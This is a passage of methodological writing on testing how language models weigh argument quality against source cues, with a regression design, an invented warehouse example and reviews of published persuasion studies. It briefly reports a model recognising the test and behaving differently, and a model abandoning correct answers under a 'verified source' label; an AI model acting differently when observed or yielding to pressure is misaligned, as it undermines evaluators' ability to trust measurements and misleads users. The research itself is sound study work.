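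Before testing any language model, the experimenter should run the analysis on recipients whose behaviour is already known. One could be modelled on the program built by Moore and colleagues, which responds only to relevant information, so a worthless cue should have no effect on it. Guo and Cui simulated three others that responded differently to evidence and pressure, and their method recovered the settings closely when it had complete data. The method could no longer distinguish a changed judgement from outward agreement when they removed the measurement taken before the final answer.

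### The regression

For each answer, the experimenter calculates the shift in log-odds from the model's no-message answer on the same topic and at the same reasoning setting. The regression is:

shift = b₀ + b₁Q + b₂C + b₃E + b₄QC + b₅QE + b₆CE + b₇QCE + error

Quality (Q), cue (C) and elaboration (E) are each coded +½ in the high condition and −½ in the low one. With this coding, b₁ is the average quality effect, b₂ is the average cue effect, and b₃ is the average effect of reasoning on the shift. b₅ is how much larger the quality effect is with reasoning on than off, and b₆ is the same for the cue effect. With 0/1 coding, b₁ would instead be the quality effect for the poor source with reasoning off.

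Both two-route theories predict a positive b₅, and Petty and Cacioppo's also predicts a negative b₆. The coefficient b₄ measures how much the quality effect depends on the cue, and b₇ measures how much that dependence changes with reasoning. To test for the bias pattern in the heuristic-systematic model, the experiment needs a third, ambiguous level of quality, where the cue effect might grow with reasoning.

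Here are invented shifts for a model in the warehouse experiment:

| Reasoning | Test result | Inspector right 80% of the time | Inspector right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 8 failures | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Off | 6 failures | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| On | 8 failures | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| On | 6 failures | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With reasoning off, the shifts average 1.1 for the strong argument and 0.7 for the weak one, a quality effect of 0.4. They average 1.4 for the better inspector and 0.4 for the worse one, a cue effect of 1.0. With reasoning on, the quality effect is 1.7 and the cue effect is 0.4. The regression therefore gives:

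- b₀ = 1.025, the average shift
- b₁ = (0.4 + 1.7) ÷ 2 = 1.05
- b₂ = (1.0 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.70
- b₃ = 1.15 − 0.90 = 0.25
- b₅ = 1.7 − 0.4 = 1.3
- b₆ = 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6
- b₄ = b₇ = 0, because the better inspector adds the same amount to both arguments

This is what Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts, but it isn't ideal reasoning. By Bayes' rule, the quality effect should be 1.96 and the cue effect 1.39, whether reasoning is on or off. Reasoning brought the invented model close to the right quality effect but made it give too little weight to an inspector who is right four times out of five. Researchers who counted every fall in the cue effect as an improvement would miss this error.

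### What each pattern would mean

The regression alone can't distinguish all the possibilities, because a model that accepts everything and a model that rejects everything both have quality and cue effects of about zero. The bare claims separate them. In the warehouse experiment, the patterns would look like this:

| Pattern | Strong argument minus weak | 80% inspector minus 50% inspector | Weak argument minus bare claim | Bare claim from the 50% inspector |
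|---|---|---|---|---|
| Led by reasons | Large | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |
| Led by cues | Near zero | Large | Near zero | Near zero |
| Led by the look of rigour | Near zero | Small or large | Large | Near zero |
| Yields to anything | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Large |
| Resists everything | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |
| Uses reliable cues rationally | 1.96 | 1.39 | 0.13 | 0 |

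A real model will probably mix these patterns. Unlike a model led by cues, a rational user of cues also responds to the argument, gives a source more weight when its stated accuracy is higher, and ignores a title that adds nothing to the record. A model that resists everything should also be shown the test result with no one arguing for a conclusion. If it then gives the right probability, it can use the evidence but doesn't when someone is trying to persuade it.

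### The closest published experiments

Zhang and colleagues used a crossed design to vary the source's record, the quality of the evidence, and whether two reports came from separate observations or the same one. They did not vary reasoning. Evidence was of high quality if it fully identified the thing in question, for example in a description of a photograph. The table shows how many percentage points each factor moved the choices of six of their thirteen models. The record column comes from the test in which the researchers swapped the two sources' records.

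| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of the record | Effect of evidence quality | Effect of separate observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 7 | 27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 12 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 9 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 9 | 70 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

When two sources disagree and differ only in their records, a reasonable model should always side with the better one, so 100 is the right figure for the record. Most of the models used the record too little, although they could all say which source was better. In Kumar and Chopra's experiment, GPT-5.4 gave up 45% of its correct trivia answers when a "verified source" contradicted them, but here an actual record of accuracy hardly affected it. The tasks are very different, but the comparison suggests that an impressive label can influence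 a model more than the reliability the label is supposed to indicate.

Zhang and colleagues measured choices instead of probabilities, so a slight preference for a source and a strong one can produce the same score. Their quality factor was also the completeness of a record, not whether an argument's conclusion followed from its premises.

In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) tested four models on twelve health claims. They crossed four levels of source authority, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, with four levels of evidence. They switched off Qwen's reasoning mode to capture its first response to the conflict.

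Their evidence levels vary the strength of the claim as well as the quality of the study. The weakest describes a pilot study in which two things "may be loosely associated", while the strongest describes a large trial "establishing a direct causal link". Each model also wrote its own counter-claims, and some were very implausible. For example, Qwen's counter-claim about daily exercise was that walking 10,000 steps raises the risk of death compared with walking 7,500.

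The study's measure is also a problem because it divides the change in a model's answer by the authority level times the evidence level. A two-point change scores 2 with the weakest source and evidence, but only 0.125 with the strongest. Low-authority sources can therefore seem especially persuasive even when the source made no difference. Grok-3's average score on a claim about the keto diet was 0.54, which is what a two-point change in all sixteen conditions would produce. The study gives reasonable evidence that it is hard to make models accept clearly false claims, but it doesn't show how models weigh authority against evidence.

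Pradhan and Goley's six-presentation experiment included some version of all three factors, but its social cues had almost no effect, so reasoning could do little to reduce that effect.

### How the design could mislead

Ceiling effects can imitate the predicted result. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that a model that already reports 100% has no room to move up. The log-odds of 100% are also infinite, so experimenters usually cap answers at, say, 99%. Suppose a perfectly Bayesian model starts at 90% instead of 20% and reads the strong argument. The better inspector should add 1.39 to the shift in log-odds, but with a cap at 99% it appears to add only 0.31. The strong argument would then appear to cancel the cue, just as the theories predict. Starting near 20% avoids most of this problem.

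Rounding adds to the problem near the ends of the scale, where a change from 98% to 99% is a log-odds shift of 0.70. Igoe and colleagues found that models stating probabilities in words used fewer than 100 distinct values across about 13,000 answers. Next-word probabilities, where available, are more precise.

Argument quality can also affect how expert the source seems, as it did in the 1981 study (7.6 after strong arguments, compared with 4.9 after weak ones). The warehouse inspector doesn't write the argument, which prevents most of this effect. If a message has a named author, the experimenter should have the model rate the author in separate conversations, and should report those ratings. Controlling for them in the regression would be a mistake, because the argument caused them and part of the quality effect would be removed.

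A model may also recognise the test and behave differently, as gpt-oss-120B did on the Asch-style tasks. Each trial should have its own conversation, since a model that sees both versions of a message can work out which digit matters. Even in separate conversations, the warehouse puzzle looks like a textbook exercise and may prompt calculations that the model wouldn't do in an ordinary chat. An argument with one broken inference, placed inside a routine task, is more realistic but has no exact benchmark, so a good experiment would include both the puzzle and the argument.

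The wording of a control can reverse a result. Guo and Cui independently varied relevant evidence and pressure from people such as managers and customers. They compared the pressure with two controls that kept the person in the prompt but didn't have them urge an answer. The second control also encouraged the model to judge by the evidence. Pressure seemed to move Qwen3-8B's choices towards the urged answer when compared with the first control (0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1), and away from it when compared with the second (−0.13).

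The results also depended on the form of the answer. When Qwen3-8B chose between supporting and opposing a claim, evidence moved it more than pressure did (0.35 for evidence, 0.12 for pressure). When it recommended an action, pressure moved it more (−0.04 for evidence, 0.18 for pressure). An experimenter who asked only one of these questions could have concluded that the model responds mainly to reasons or mainly to pressure, depending on the question.

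The last problem is having too few topics. Running one prompt a hundred times gives a precise answer about that prompt, but says little about the next one. Guo and Cui used 36 scenarios, and Qwen3-8B's average response to evidence was 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 10.1. The number of topics that gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect is roughly:

topics = (2.8 × standard deviation of the effect across topics ÷ size of the effect)²

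If the standard deviation is 2, an experiment needs about 19 topics to detect an interaction of 1.3, as in the invented example, and about 350 to detect one of 0.3. The large replications with people found small interactions, so planning for 350 topics is safer.
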